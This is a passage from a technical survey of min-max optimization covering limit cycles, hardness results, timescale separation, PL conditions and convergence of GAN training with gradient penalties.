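Runs that start next to the stationary point spiral into it, and runs that start on the inner circle spiral out to the ring. The same theorem shows that the boundary between these two sets of starting points contains another closed loop, which repels the players. In continuous time no path can cross this inner loop, so a run that starts outside it never reaches the stationary point. Noise in the gradients can carry a discrete run across, but Hsieh and colleagues concluded that, with enough noise, the loop repels the methods with high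 probability. In their simulations extragradient, optimistic GDA and several second-order methods ended on the outer loop, and Adam did not reach the stationary point either. Hsieh and colleagues also averaged the iterates over time, as is common in convex-concave problems, and found that the average can settle at a point that is not stationary.

Hsieh and colleagues call the stationary point desirable, but it fails the second-derivative test for a local minimax point because the adversary is at a local minimum of its own payoff. By moving to y = 1.32, the adversary could raise the loss from about −0.03 to about 0.27. The example proves that gradient methods can be unable to reach a stable point from most starting positions, but not that they miss a good model.

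### A game in which no algorithm ends well

One might hope that a cleverer algorithm would always find an acceptable point. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, constructed a game in which there is none to find. Each player minimizes its own loss, and the interactions between them are zero-sum. Terms that depend only on the other player's variable don't affect a player's gradient, so the players follow the same gradients as in the min-max game

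f = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy − y⁶/6 + y²/2 + ¼(y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)).

The only stationary point is the origin, where the curvature is −1 for the learner and +1 for the adversary, so each player can do better by moving in either direction. Far from the origin, each player's own loss grows without limit.

Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it stops only at stationary points and if, with suitable settings, it almost never converges to points like this origin. In this game, an algorithm must diverge to infinite loss for both players, converge to the origin, stop at a point where some gradient is not zero, or keep moving in a bounded region forever. A reasonable algorithm can only diverge or keep moving forever. Ordinary minimization has no such examples, because a continuous loss that grows to infinity in every direction always has a global minimum.

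Algorithms can fail even when a game has a good solution. For any reasonable algorithm and any fixed distribution of starting points, Letcher altered the game in a tiny region around the origin to make the origin a strict local equilibrium. The algorithm still cycles or diverges with probability as close to one as desired, because it almost never starts near enough to the origin. Neither Letcher nor Hsieh and colleagues determined whether such cycles occur in large problems such as GANs. Intuition from two dimensions, where a loop separates the points inside it from those outside, may not carry over because paths can go around a loop when there are more variables.

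### A condition under which extragradient escapes

If f satisfies certain conditions, a modified extragradient provably converges even when plain GDA cycles. Let z stand for both players' variables together and let F(z) be the gradient with the adversary's part reversed, so that GDA steps along −F(z). In a convex-concave game with a solution z*, the dot product of F(z) and z − z* is never negative, which means that GDA's direction never points away from the solution. The weak Minty condition relaxes this to

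F(z) · (z − z*) ≥ ρ |F(z)|² for every z,

where ρ can be negative. GDA's direction may then point away from z*, but only to a degree that the size of the gradient limits.

Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan introduced this condition in 2021 with EG+, a version of extragradient whose real step is half as long as its trial step. Their guarantee requires ρ to be above −1/(8L), where L bounds how quickly the gradients change. In *Escaping limit cycles*, Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023) lowered this limit to −1/(2L) and allowed the players to have constraints.

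A short calculation for the case without constraints shows why the trial step must be long. Let the trial point be w = z − γF(z), with γ at most 1/L. The gradient then changes by no more than its own length between z and w, which implies that F(w) · F(z) is at least ½|F(w)|². Applying the condition at w gives

F(w) · (z − z*) = F(w) · (w − z*) + γ F(w) · F(z) ≥ (ρ + γ/2) |F(w)|².

If γ is larger than −2ρ, the right-hand side is positive, and a short enough real step along −F(w) brings the players closer to z*. Since γ cannot exceed 1/L, ρ must be above −1/(2L). Pethick and colleagues proved that the real step can be any fraction of the trial step below 1 + 2ρ/γ, and that the smallest squared gradient over T steps falls in proportion to 1/T. They also constructed problems on which EG+ with fixed steps fails once ρ is too negative, so the limits are tight for methods of this type.

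The near-bilinear game satisfies the condition with ρ = −e. With z* at the origin, F(z) · z equals −e(y² − y⁴) and |F(z)|² is at least y², so F(z) · z is never below −e|F(z)|². For small e, L is close to 1 near the cycle, so the requirement is that e be below about ½. With e = 0.1, a trial step of 0.5 and a real step of 0.25 are enough for convergence. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Hsieh and colleagues, since their steps shrink to zero and these do not. But the method converges to the origin, where the adversary is at a local minimum of its own payoff.

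In the Forsaken game, ρ is too negative for EG+, and Pethick and colleagues observed EG+ converging to the attracting cycle. Their method, CurvatureEG+, uses the second derivatives at the current point to choose the longest safe trial step, which can be much longer than 1/L. CurvatureEG+ escaped the cycle and reached the stationary point.

The weak Minty condition therefore guarantees convergence to a stationary point, but that point can still be a poor solution. The condition is also hard to use in practice because it must hold at every z with respect to an unknown point z*, and no test confirms it for a neural network.

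### How many queries minimization needs

One can ask how much work it takes to find any approximate stationary point, whether or not it is a good solution. A standard measure is the number of queries, where each query returns the value and gradient of f at one point.

In minimization, gradient descent is guaranteed to reach a point with a small gradient within a number of steps that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Suppose the loss varies by at most 1 and its gradient is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the gradient changes by no more than the distance moved. While the gradient's norm exceeds ε, each gradient step of size 1 lowers the loss by at least ε²/2, so there can be at most 2/ε² such steps. For ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 steps.

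The argument relies on a loss that falls at every step, and min-max problems have no such quantity. A stationary point nevertheless exists when f is smooth and each player's variables stay in a bounded box. GDA with projection, which moves any point that leaves the box back to its edge, is a continuous map from the box to itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, every such map has a fixed point, and the fixed points of this map are exactly the stationary points of the game. The proof does not provide an efficient way to find a stationary point.

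### Hardness with coupled constraints

In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) obtained the first strong results on the difficulty of finding an approximate local equilibrium. They proved that the problem is PPAD-complete when the constraints couple the players, so that one player's available choices depend on the other's choice.

PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. Its defining problem uses an enormous network of one-way links in which each node has at most one link in and one link out, so the network consists of separate paths, loops and isolated nodes. Given a program that returns the neighbours of any node and a known start of one path, the task is to find another endpoint of any path. One must exist because the known path has to end somewhere, but that path may be exponentially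 long, and nobody knows an efficient general method for finding an endpoint. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also solve this one efficiently, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game is also PPAD-complete.

Daskalakis and colleagues also proved a lower bound that does not depend on any unproven assumption about PPAD. With coupled constraints, every algorithm that works by querying f and its gradient needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of the dimension, 1/ε or the smoothness constants of f.

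The proofs rely on the coupling between x and y. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) explain in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the constructions use a function of the form F(x) · (x − y), where F is a map whose equilibria are hard to find. The gradient with respect to y is −F(x), and the gradient with respect to x is F(x) plus a term proportional to x − y. The coupled constraints force x and y to be almost equal, which makes this term negligible, so both players face the same hard problem.

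Most machine learning problems have no such constraints, since the values a discriminator's weights can take don't depend on the generator. The distinction matters because, as Bernasconi and colleagues point out, the earlier query bound holds even if f is concave in y, a case that is tractable when the constraints are independent.

### Hardness with independent constraints

Bernasconi and Castiglioni settled the independent case in February 2026 by proving that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-hard even when each player chooses a point in a box.

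The usual way to encode a fixed-point problem in a game is to make one player copy the other. This fails in a min-max game because if the copier gains by being close, the other player gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead built f from a circuit of logic gates. Each node of the circuit has a group of variables for each player, and represents a 1 if the two groups are far apart and a 0 if they are close. If all the gates give the right output at a stationary point of f, the point solves the circuit, which is a PPAD-hard problem. If a gate fails, its two groups are close when they should be far apart, and the variables at that gate solve a second PPAD-hard problem, which the construction embeds in each gate. Earlier constructions used coupled constraints to impose this closeness.

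Another obstacle is that a node's variables also feed into later gates, which disturbs their gradients by an unknown amount. To handle this, the construction makes n copies of each variable pair and adds a term Mᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² to the i-th copy, where the numbers Mᵢ are evenly spaced over a range. The disturbance grows only like log n, so a modest range is enough for some of the Mᵢ to nearly cancel it. The copies with those Mᵢ behave as the circuit requires.

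PPAD-hardness is conditional, because nobody has proved that PPAD problems lack efficient algorithms. In May 2026 Bernasconi and colleagues proved an unconditional lower bound for algorithms that work by queries. For smooth f on a box, any such algorithm that finds an ε-approximate stationary point needs exponentially many queries in the dimension d, even if 1/ε grows only polynomially with d. The bound holds however much computation the algorithm does between queries.

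Their proof starts from a fixed-point search on a grid. Each grid point carries d signs, one per coordinate, which indicate whether to move up or down. On the edges of the grid, the signs always point inwards. The task is to find a cluster of neighbouring points that together show both signs in every coordinate, which is a discrete version of a fixed point. A result from 1989 implies that this takes at least 2^(cd) queries for some constant c > 0, even on a grid with a fixed number of points along each side. The cluster can lie at the end of a long winding path, and each query reveals the signs at only one point.

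The proof next turns the grid search into a circuit. The February circuit could not give a query bound because the algorithm had access to all of it, so Bernasconi and colleagues added an oracle gate, which looks up the hidden signs whenever its inputs are proper zeros and ones. The circuit needs at most about d³ nodes, so solving it still takes exponentially many look-ups. Finally, the proof converts the circuit into a smooth function f, using smooth steps between 0 and 1 so that computing f or its gradient at any point takes only polynomially many look-ups. An algorithm that found a stationary point of f in a few queries would therefore solve the grid search in a few look-ups, which is impossible.

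### One variable per player

The exponential bound depends on having many variables. If each player controls a single number between 0 and 1, a program can find an approximate stationary point by checking a grid of about 1/ε² points. In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (October 2026) asked whether there is a much faster method, whose running time grows only with the number of digits of accuracy. Bisection does this when finding a root of a function of one variable, taking about 20 steps to reach an accuracy of one in a million.

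Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the answer is no for deterministic algorithms that query f and its gradient. Up to a constant factor, such algorithms need at least 1/√ε queries, or about 1,000 for the same accuracy. If the algorithm can also inspect the program that computes f, the problem is CLS-hard. CLS is the part of PPAD in which some quantity also improves at every step along the path, and it includes finding stationary points in minimization. CLS-hardness is therefore weaker than PPAD-hardness. It means the one-variable game is at least as hard as minimization to high accuracy, but leaves open whether it is harder.

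Kalavasis and colleagues also report that two other groups proved PPAD-hardness in 2026 for quadratic f with many variables. Without constraints, the stationary points of a quadratic function are easy to find by solving a system of linear equations. The difficulty in the constrained problem comes from working out which variables are at the edges of the box.

### What the lower bounds leave open

These results are about worst cases. The query bound means that for every algorithm there is some smooth function, constructed for the purpose, on which it is slow. It does not imply that the loss of a GAN or of an adversarially trained classifier is such a function. Worst-case hardness does not always predict practice in minimization either, since finding the global minimum of a nonconvex function is intractable in the worst case, yet training large networks by gradient descent works well. However,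 gradient descent in minimization is still guaranteed to find a stationary point in about 1/ε² steps, and the 2026 results rule out any comparable guarantee for nonconvex-nonconcave games in general.

Despite the hardness results, convergence is still possible given enough time. STay-ON-the-Ridge, a second-order method published by Daskalakis and colleagues in 2022, reaches a stationary point of any smooth f on a box, under some technical conditions. It starts in a corner and handles the variables one at a time, moving along a curve on which the earlier variables remain at their own first-order optimum. If the curve reaches the edge of the box, the method may have to go back to an earlier variable. No measure of progress improves steadily along the way, but the method still terminates because each stage has at most one possible predecessor and at most one successor, so the path cannot enter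 a loop and must end at a solution.

This is the same argument that defines PPAD, and the route can be equally long. Daskalakis and colleagues prove a finite bound on the running time but not a polynomial one, and the PPAD-hardness result makes a polynomial bound unlikely in general. In two small test games, their method started from a corner and went almost directly to the solution, while GDA and extragradient either circled or converged only from nearby starting points.

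Another response is to look for structure that real networks share and the hard examples lack. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, studied hidden convexity, in which f is convex-concave in the outputs of the two networks although it is neither convex nor concave in their weights. Their objective is

f = I₁(learner's outputs) + I₂(both networks' outputs) − I₃(adversary's outputs),

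where I₁ and I₃ are strongly convex, meaning that their curvature stays above a positive constant, and I₂ is bilinear. In terms of the outputs, this is like the game xy with helpful curvature added for each player, on which GDA with small steps converges.

Training the weights preserves this good behaviour as long as small changes in them can move the outputs in any direction. The gradient with respect to the weights is then zero only if the gradient with respect to the outputs is zero, so every stationary point is an equilibrium. The condition on the weights can fail during training, for instance if some hidden units become redundant. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that very wide networks satisfy it at random initialization and that alternating GDA reaches the equilibrium before the weights have moved far enough to violate it. Convergence is exponentially fast, with high probability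 over the initialization.

The theorem has demanding conditions:

- Both networks have a single hidden layer and a smooth activation function, which excludes the common ReLU, though the proof may extend to it.
- The initial weights are random Gaussian numbers with suitably small variances, and the training inputs are sufficiently varied.
- An equilibrium exists, and the players alternate with suitable fixed step sizes. In the underlying convergence result, the learner's step is much smaller than the adversary's.
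- The width of each hidden layer grows at least as n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d the number of inputs.

The last condition requires far wider networks than those used in practice. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, n³/d is about 40 billion hidden units, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For ordinary training of similar networks, a width proportional to n is enough. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis attribute the gap to the more general losses they allow, which make it harder to bound how far the weights move. They acknowledge that networks in use are deep, with layers of fixed width. The bilinear coupling is also restrictive, because the discriminator in a standard GAN takes the generator's samples as input, so the loss is not generally bilinear in the two networks' outputs.

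## Letting the adversary learn faster: timescale separation

In most of the examples so far, the learner and the adversary had the same learning rate. But a min-max problem is asymmetric, because the learner's choice is evaluated only after the adversary has responded to it. Timescale separation gives the adversary a larger learning rate, so that it nearly finishes responding before the learner has moved far. The timescale ratio τ is the adversary's learning rate divided by the learner's.

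When the adversary plays its unique best response, the learner's gradient of f equals the gradient of the max function Φ. A small change in x affects Φ both directly and by shifting the best response, but f is flat in y at its maximum, so the shift has no first-order effect. In the earlier game f = −x² + 5xy − y², for example, the learner's gradient at the best response y = 2.5x is −2x + 12.5x = 10.5x, which is the slope of Φ(x) = 5.25x². A learner with a sufficiently fast adversary therefore approximately does gradient descent on Φ, and Φ falls as the loss does in ordinary training.

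### Two quadratic games

If both players move continuously in this game, x changes at the rate 2x − 5y and y at the rate τ(5x − 2y). The matrix of these rates is:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| rate of x | 2 | −5 |
| rate of y | 5τ | −2τ |

Players that follow such rates settle at the origin exactly when the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is negative and the determinant is positive. The trace is 2 − 2τ and the determinant is −4τ + 25τ = 21τ, so the origin, which is a local minimax point, attracts the players only if τ is above 1. The learner's own curvature pushes the players outwards, while the adversary's curvature pulls them inwards with a strength proportional to τ. At τ = 1 the two effects cancel and the players circle the origin.

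The opposite happens in the game

f = 1.5x² + 3xy + 0.5y².

Its only stationary point is also the origin, where the adversary is at a minimum of its own payoff and could make the loss arbitrarily large by moving away. Under GDA, x changes at rate −3x − 3y and y at rate τ(3x + y), so the trace is τ − 3 and the determinant is 6τ. The origin attracts GDA when τ is below 3 and repels it when τ is above 3. At equal learning rates (τ = 1), training would settle there with both gradients at zero, although the learner has no protection against the adversary.

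The general formulas for one variable per player, written with the curvatures fxx and fyy and the interaction fxy, explain both cases:

trace = τ fyy − fxx, determinant = τ(fxy² − fxx fyy).

Raising τ gives the adversary's curvature more weight in the trace but doesn't change the sign of the determinant. For large enough τ, the trace is negative if the adversary is at a strict local maximum and positive if it is at a strict local minimum. At the stationary point of the Forsaken game, fxx is about 0.46 and fyy about 0.37, so GDA stops converging to it once τ exceeds about 1.2. In the game f = xy, both curvatures are zero, so the trace is zero for every τ, which is why no constant ratio helped there.

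### The stability theorem

Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, proved a version for any number of variables. A strict local minimax point is one that satisfies the second-derivative test with strict inequalities. Apart from degenerate cases in which some of the relevant curvatures are zero, a stationary point attracts GDA for all τ above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. Any other stationary point that is stable at equal speeds becomes unstable above some finite ratio. Jin and colleagues had shown this only in the limit as τ goes to infinity.

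Fiez and Ratliff also showed how to calculate the threshold for a given local minimax point. The eigenvalues of the matrix of rates change continuously with τ, so a point can gain or lose stability only when an eigenvalue crosses the imaginary axis. They constructed a polynomial in τ that is zero at every such crossing, and its largest positive root is the threshold. For the first quadratic above, that root is τ = 1. The calculation uses the second derivatives at the solution, which are not known before training.

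The theorem applies only near a stationary point, and Fiez and Ratliff note that it does not rule out limit cycles elsewhere. The ratio τ also affects which solution GDA reaches. In one of their test games, a run from (−10, −2) with τ = 1 ended at a Nash equilibrium near (10.6, −9.0). With larger τ, runs from the same start went to a much closer local minimax point near (−11.0, −11.0). From some other starting points, the players had reached no equilibrium after 75,000 steps.

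### The price in speed

A larger ratio usually means a smaller step for the learner, because the adversary overshoots its best response if its own step is too large for the curvature of its problem. The next table shows the effect of raising the ratio for f = −x² + 5xy − y², with simultaneous updates and the adversary's step fixed at 0.1.

| τ | Learner's step | Steps needed to halve the distance to the solution |
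|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | diverges |
| 2 | 0.05 | diverges slowly |
| 5 | 0.02 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.0043 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | about 660 |

At τ = 2 the players would converge in continuous time, but finite steps push them outwards slightly more than the curvature pulls them in. The rotation disappears at about τ = 23. Beyond that, the adversary is already close to its best response, and a larger ratio only slows the learner down.

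How large must the ratio be in general? Let L bound how quickly the gradients change, let μ be the smallest curvature of the adversary's problem, and let κ = L/μ. Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, used the game

f = −(L/2)x² + Lxy − (μ/2)y²,

whose trace is L − τμ. GDA therefore fails to converge unless τ is above κ. They also proved that τ = 2κ is enough for convergence near any strict local minimax point, and that above this value the number of steps grows in proportion to τ. In their experiments, however, GANs trained on handwritten digits and small photographs produced good images with equal learning rates of 0.001. The worst-case ratio can thus be much larger than a particular problem needs.

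### Four ratios on image GANs

Using a separate learning rate for each network is established practice in GAN training. To test the effect of the ratio, Fiez and Ratliff fixed the generator's initial learning rate at 0.0001 and set the discriminator's to 1, 2, 4 or 8 times that. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, with three runs per setting. A gradient penalty discouraged steep discriminator gradients at real images. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The scores are for the weaker of two penalty strengths after 300,000 updates, using a slowly updated moving average of the generator's weights.

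| τ | FID on CIFAR-10 | FID on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.40 | 5.72 |
| 2 | 18.50 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 17.72 | 4.95 |
| 8 | 18.45 | 5.21 |

Most of the gain came from doubling the discriminator's rate, and the largest ratio was worse than 4 on both datasets. The difference between ratios 2 and 4 on CelebA is within measurement error. Averaging the generator's weights over a longer period also lowered the CIFAR-10 score, by 3.7 at τ = 1 and by 2.6 at τ = 8. The smaller drop at τ = 8 would be expected if a faster discriminator had already damped some of the oscillation.

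The experiment is only indirect evidence for the theorem. The generator and discriminator had slightly different objectives, so the game was not exactly zero-sum, and the optimizer was RMSprop, which adapts the step size of each parameter. The generator's learning rate was fixed, so raising the ratio also raised the discriminator's rate. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from raising a discriminator rate that was too low at 0.0001.

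### Guarantees from any starting point

Lin and colleagues proved that GDA with separated speeds finds nearly stationary points of Φ from any starting point if the adversary's problem is concave. Suppose first that it is strongly concave, with curvature of at least μ. When the learner moves, the best response moves at most κ times as far. If the learner's steps are of order 1/(κ²L) and the adversary's are of order 1/L, so that τ is of order κ², each adversary step reduces the distance to the best response by more than the learner's step increases it, unless that distance is already small. The gradient of Φ then falls below ε at some iterate within order κ²/ε² steps.

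Gradient descent on Φ itself would need order κ/ε² steps, because the gradient of Φ can change about κ times as quickly as that of f. Following a moving adversary adds another factor of κ to this bound. With noisy gradients, the guarantee requires order κ³/ε⁴ gradient evaluations.

Without a minimum curvature, the best response can jump. In group DRO, for example, the adversary moves all its weight from one group to another as soon as the second group's loss is higher. Φ then has kinks, so Lin and colleagues measured the gradient of a smoothed version of it. Their bound rises to order 1/ε⁶ steps, or 1/ε⁸ with noisy gradients, and the required ratio is of order 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the ratio is 10,000 and the bound without noise is a million steps.

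These guarantees apply to some iterate along the run, not necessarily the last one. They hold even for f = xy with y between −1 and 1, because they allow the adversary to keep moving after the learner gets close to a stationary point.

Lin and colleagues also compared two ways to train image classifiers against perturbed inputs, with a penalty on the size of the perturbation that made the adversary's problem close to strongly concave. One method took 20 adversary steps per learner step, with both learning rates at 0.001. The other took one step each but lowered the learner's rate to 0.00005, one-twentieth of the adversary's. For the same running time, the second method had higher test accuracy on all three datasets.

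### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

Neural networks rarely give the adversary a concave problem, so researchers have looked for weaker conditions. A function g satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition if, for some μ > 0 and at every point,

|∇g|² ≥ 2μ(g − min g).

The gradient is then zero only where g is at its global minimum, and gradient descent with a suitable step size converges exponentially fast even if g is not convex. For example, z² + 3 sin² z is not convex but has only one stationary point. For a maximizing player, the condition applies to the negative of its payoff. A game satisfies the two-sided PL condition if both players' problems satisfy the PL condition with the same μ, whatever the other player does.

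Each player could therefore solve its own problem by following its gradient if the other stood still. Doan (2021), in *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, proved that the players also converge together if they move continuously at sufficiently different speeds and a Nash equilibrium exists. The proof tracks the quantity

V = (Φ(x) − min Φ) + (1/10)(Φ(x) − f(x, y)).

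The first part is the learner's distance from its best possible loss, and the second is proportional to how far the adversary lags behind its best response. Either part can rise for a while, but with a ratio of 10M²/μ², the sum falls at least as fast as exp(−t/(20κ²)). Here M bounds how strongly each player's gradient depends on the other's variables, and κ is now M/μ.

When both players learn at the same speed, they can fail to converge even if the objective satisfies the two-sided PL condition. Mourrat (2026), in *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, constructed a smooth function of two variables that satisfies this condition on a square and has a single stationary point, a Nash equilibrium at the origin. Players that start close to the origin converge to it, but those that start in a region farther out move around a closed loop forever.

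The construction starts from the level lines of f, the curves on which f is constant. Let (v₁, v₂) be the direction of the level line at each point. It is perpendicular to the gradient of f, so v₁ ∇x f + v₂ ∇y f = 0. Mourrat chose the level lines so that, away from the origin, (−v₁, v₂) is proportional to the gradient of another function E. Since GDA moves in the direction (−∇x f, ∇y f), E changes at a rate proportional to

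(−v₁)(−∇x f) + v₂ ∇y f = 0.

The players therefore stay on a curve of constant E, and these curves are closed loops around the origin.

Mourrat then strengthened the example by replacing f with exp(bf)/b. At each point, this multiplies both players' gradients by the same positive number, so they follow the same loops at a different speed. For large b, the new function is strongly convex in x and still satisfies the PL condition in y. So even a learner with a strongly convex problem can circle when the adversary learns at the same rate.

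Mourrat's loops neither attract nor repel nearby paths, and the proof covers only continuous motion.

### Stochastic gradients under a one-sided condition

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, Ha (2026) extended the problem to finite steps and studied how well GDA performs with noisy gradients when only the adversary's problem satisfies the PL condition. For any ratio below a constant times κ², where κ = L/μ, and any non-increasing step schedule, Ha constructed a game on which GDA circles and the gradient of Φ never becomes small. The learner controls two numbers and the adversary five. Φ is a convex quadratic, so gradient descent on Φ would solve the problem easily. The result holds for simultaneous and alternating updates, even with exact gradients.

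Ratios above κ² also have drawbacks. The learner's steps become smaller, so the part of the bound that doesn't depend on noise grows as τ/ε². Noise in the adversary's gradient also displaces the adversary, and the learner responds by moving away from its own solution. In Ha's construction, undoing this movement takes about τ/κ² times as long as causing it.

With the best fixed ratio, which is of order κ², stochastic GDA needs a number of steps of order

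κ²/ε² + κ⁴σ²/ε⁴,

where σ² is the variance of the gradients. Ha showed that this rate is tight, so no choice of fixed ratio and non-increasing steps improves on it in the worst case.

A smoothed version of alternating GDA does better. It pulls the learner towards a slowly moving average of its past positions and needs κ/ε² + κ²σ²/ε⁴ steps, up to logarithmic factors. For κ = 100, the noise term is 10,000 times smaller. Methods with momentum reduce the dependence on accuracy to 1/ε³ under stronger assumptions about the noise. The lower bound also does not cover schedules whose step sizes increase or become negative, such as those of Shugart and Altschuler.

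These rates are averages over the randomness of training, so they are a poor guide to any single run. Ha (2026) showed in *High Probability Convergence Guarantees of Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent* that stochastic GDA cannot in general guarantee convergence with high probability if the noise is heavy-tailed, with very large errors more common than under a normal distribution. Clipping the gradients, which caps their length before each step, restores the guarantee.

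### A very fast adversary in the near-bilinear game

A fast adversary follows its gradient to a local maximum, which may not be its best response. The game f = xy + e(y²/2 − y⁴/4), which has a limit cycle at equal speeds, shows what this does to the learner. The adversary's gradient is x + e(y − y³), so a very fast adversary is always at a point where

x = e(y³ − y).

Such a point is a local maximum of the adversary's payoff only if its curvature, e(1 − 3y²), is negative, which requires y to be above 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 or below −0.577. These two ranges are separate branches of local maxima. On the upper branch, y³ − y stays above its value at y = 1/√3, which is −2/(3√3) ≈ −0.385, so this branch exists only for x above −0.385e. By symmetry, the lower branch exists only for x below 0.385e. Between these limits the adversary has two local maxima.

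Suppose the adversary is on the upper branch. Since y is positive, the learner lowers x. When x becomes negative, the adversary's best response is on the lower branch, but the adversary stays on the upper branch because y is still at a local maximum. As x approaches −0.385e, y falls to 0.577 and this local maximum disappears. The adversary then moves to the only remaining local maximum, at y = −2/√3 ≈ −1.155. Since y is now negative, the learner raises x until it reaches 0.385e, where the lower branch ends and the adversary jumps back to the upper branch at y ≈ 1.155.

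The learner thus never settles at x = 0, its best choice, but stays within about 0.385e of it. Along a branch, x changes by e(3y² − 1) for each unit change in y. Since the learner moves at speed y, the time each crossing takes is the integral of e(3y − 1/y) from y = 0.577 to y = 1.155, or e(1.5 − ln 2) ≈ 0.81e.

The adversary has to be very fast for this description to hold. Eliminating x from the two players' equations gives the van der Pol oscillator, a standard equation for self-sustaining oscillations, with nonlinear damping of strength e√τ. When this strength is small, the learner swings about 1.15/√τ to either side. For e = 0.1, raising τ from 1 to 10 shrinks the swing from about 1.15 to about 0.37. The swing gets close to its limit of 0.385e = 0.0385 only when τ is in the thousands.

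Separation helps the learner considerably. At either end of the swing, Φ equals 2e/3, or 0.067 for e = 0.1, compared with about 2.2 at the ends of the equal-speed cycle. The minimum of Φ is 0.025. If the adversary always found its best response, it would switch branches as soon as x changed sign, and a learner with small steps would then stay near 0. Gradient ascent, however fast, follows a local maximum until that maximum disappears, so the learner overshoots by an amount proportional to e. The overshoot is small here only because the term that creates the two branches is small.

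## Generative adversarial networks: instability and the methods that stabilized them

GAN training can fail to converge even when the generator and discriminator have only one parameter each. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) built such a model, the Dirac-GAN, in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* and used it to compare the stabilizing methods proposed at the time. One method that converged, a penalty on large discriminator gradients, is still used in GANs with billions of parameters.

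### The Dirac-GAN

The Dirac-GAN has the same players as the tiny GAN behind the game xy: the real data are always 0, the generator outputs x, and y is the slope of the discriminator. Its name comes from the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on a single point. A high score marks a sample as generated. The objective is

f(x, y) = ℓ(xy) + ℓ(0), with ℓ(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)).

This is the original GAN loss when all the real data sit at one point. The real sample always scores 0, so the loss varies only with the generated sample's score. Replacing ℓ(t) with t gives the bilinear game xy.

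If both players move continuously, x changes at the rate −ℓ′(xy)y and y at the rate ℓ′(xy)x. The two contributions to x² + y² cancel, so the players circle the origin, just as they do in the game xy. Near the origin ℓ′(xy) is almost equal to c = ℓ′(0), which is ½ for this loss, and the matrix of rates is:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| rate of x | 0 | −c |
| rate of y | c | 0 |

Its trace is 0 and its determinant is c², so its eigenvalues solve λ² + c² = 0, which gives λ = ±ic. Their real part is zero, so the players don't move inwards. Mescheder and colleagues found that with finite steps, simultaneous updates spiral outwards and alternating updates cycle, as they do on xy.

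Nothing draws the discriminator's slope back to zero. At x = 0 the discriminator's gradient vanishes for every y, so even a generator that starts exactly on the data moves away unless the slope is zero.

A faster discriminator does not help. For any x other than 0, a steeper slope of the right sign always raises f, so the discriminator has no best response and f approaches −log 2 without reaching it. At x = 0, f equals −log 4. The generator's worst-case loss is therefore constant except at the solution, where it is lower, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Mescheder and colleagues found that separate learning rates for the two players did not produce convergence here.

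The Dirac-GAN is a small model, but it isolates an effect that probably also occurs with images. Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2017 that GAN training converges near a solution if the real and generated distributions both have a density, meaning that they spread over the whole space of possible samples. The distribution of photographs probably has no density, because photographs occupy a thin set among all possible pixel combinations. A discriminator can be steep in the directions that lead off this set without misjudging any real image. Data that lie very close to a thin set, but not exactly on it, give eigenvalues close to the imaginary axis, so training can converge but requires very small steps.

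### A penalty on the discriminator's slope

R1 is a penalty that the discriminator pays for steep gradients at real samples. It equals g/2 times the average squared length of the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to its input. R2 is the same quantity at generated samples. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is y everywhere, so both penalties equal (g/2)y², and both add −gy to the rate of y. The bottom right entry of the matrix changes from 0 to −g, and the eigenvalues now solve λ² + gλ + c² = 0:

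λ = −g/2 ± √(g²/4 − c²).

For every positive g the real parts are negative, so the players converge if they start close enough and take small enough steps. When g is below 2c, the square root is imaginary and the players spiral inwards, but above 2c they no longer rotate. The next table shows this for c = ½.

| Penalty g | Eigenvalues | Time to halve the distance, in the long run | Largest stable step, simultaneous GDA |
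|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | never | none |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.50i | 14 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | about 1.4 | 4 |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.97 | 28 | 0.2 |

With the weak penalty, the players' distance from the solution shrinks by nearly half on each turn around it. The strong penalty converges more slowly because it keeps the discriminator nearly flat, so the generator receives almost no gradient. The second-derivative test for local minimax points leads to the same conclusion. The penalty gives the objective a curvature of −g in the discriminator's parameter, which makes the origin a strict local minimax point. The max function then has curvature c²/g, which shrinks as g grows.

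Mescheder and colleagues extended the result to general GANs trained with R1 or R2. They proved that simultaneous and alternating updates converge at an exponential rate if training starts close to a solution and the learning rates are small enough. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any deviation from them. In their image experiments, which included all 1,000 ImageNet classes and faces at 1024×1024 pixels, training soon collapsed without a penalty but remained stable with R1.

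### Penalties and constraints that fail the test

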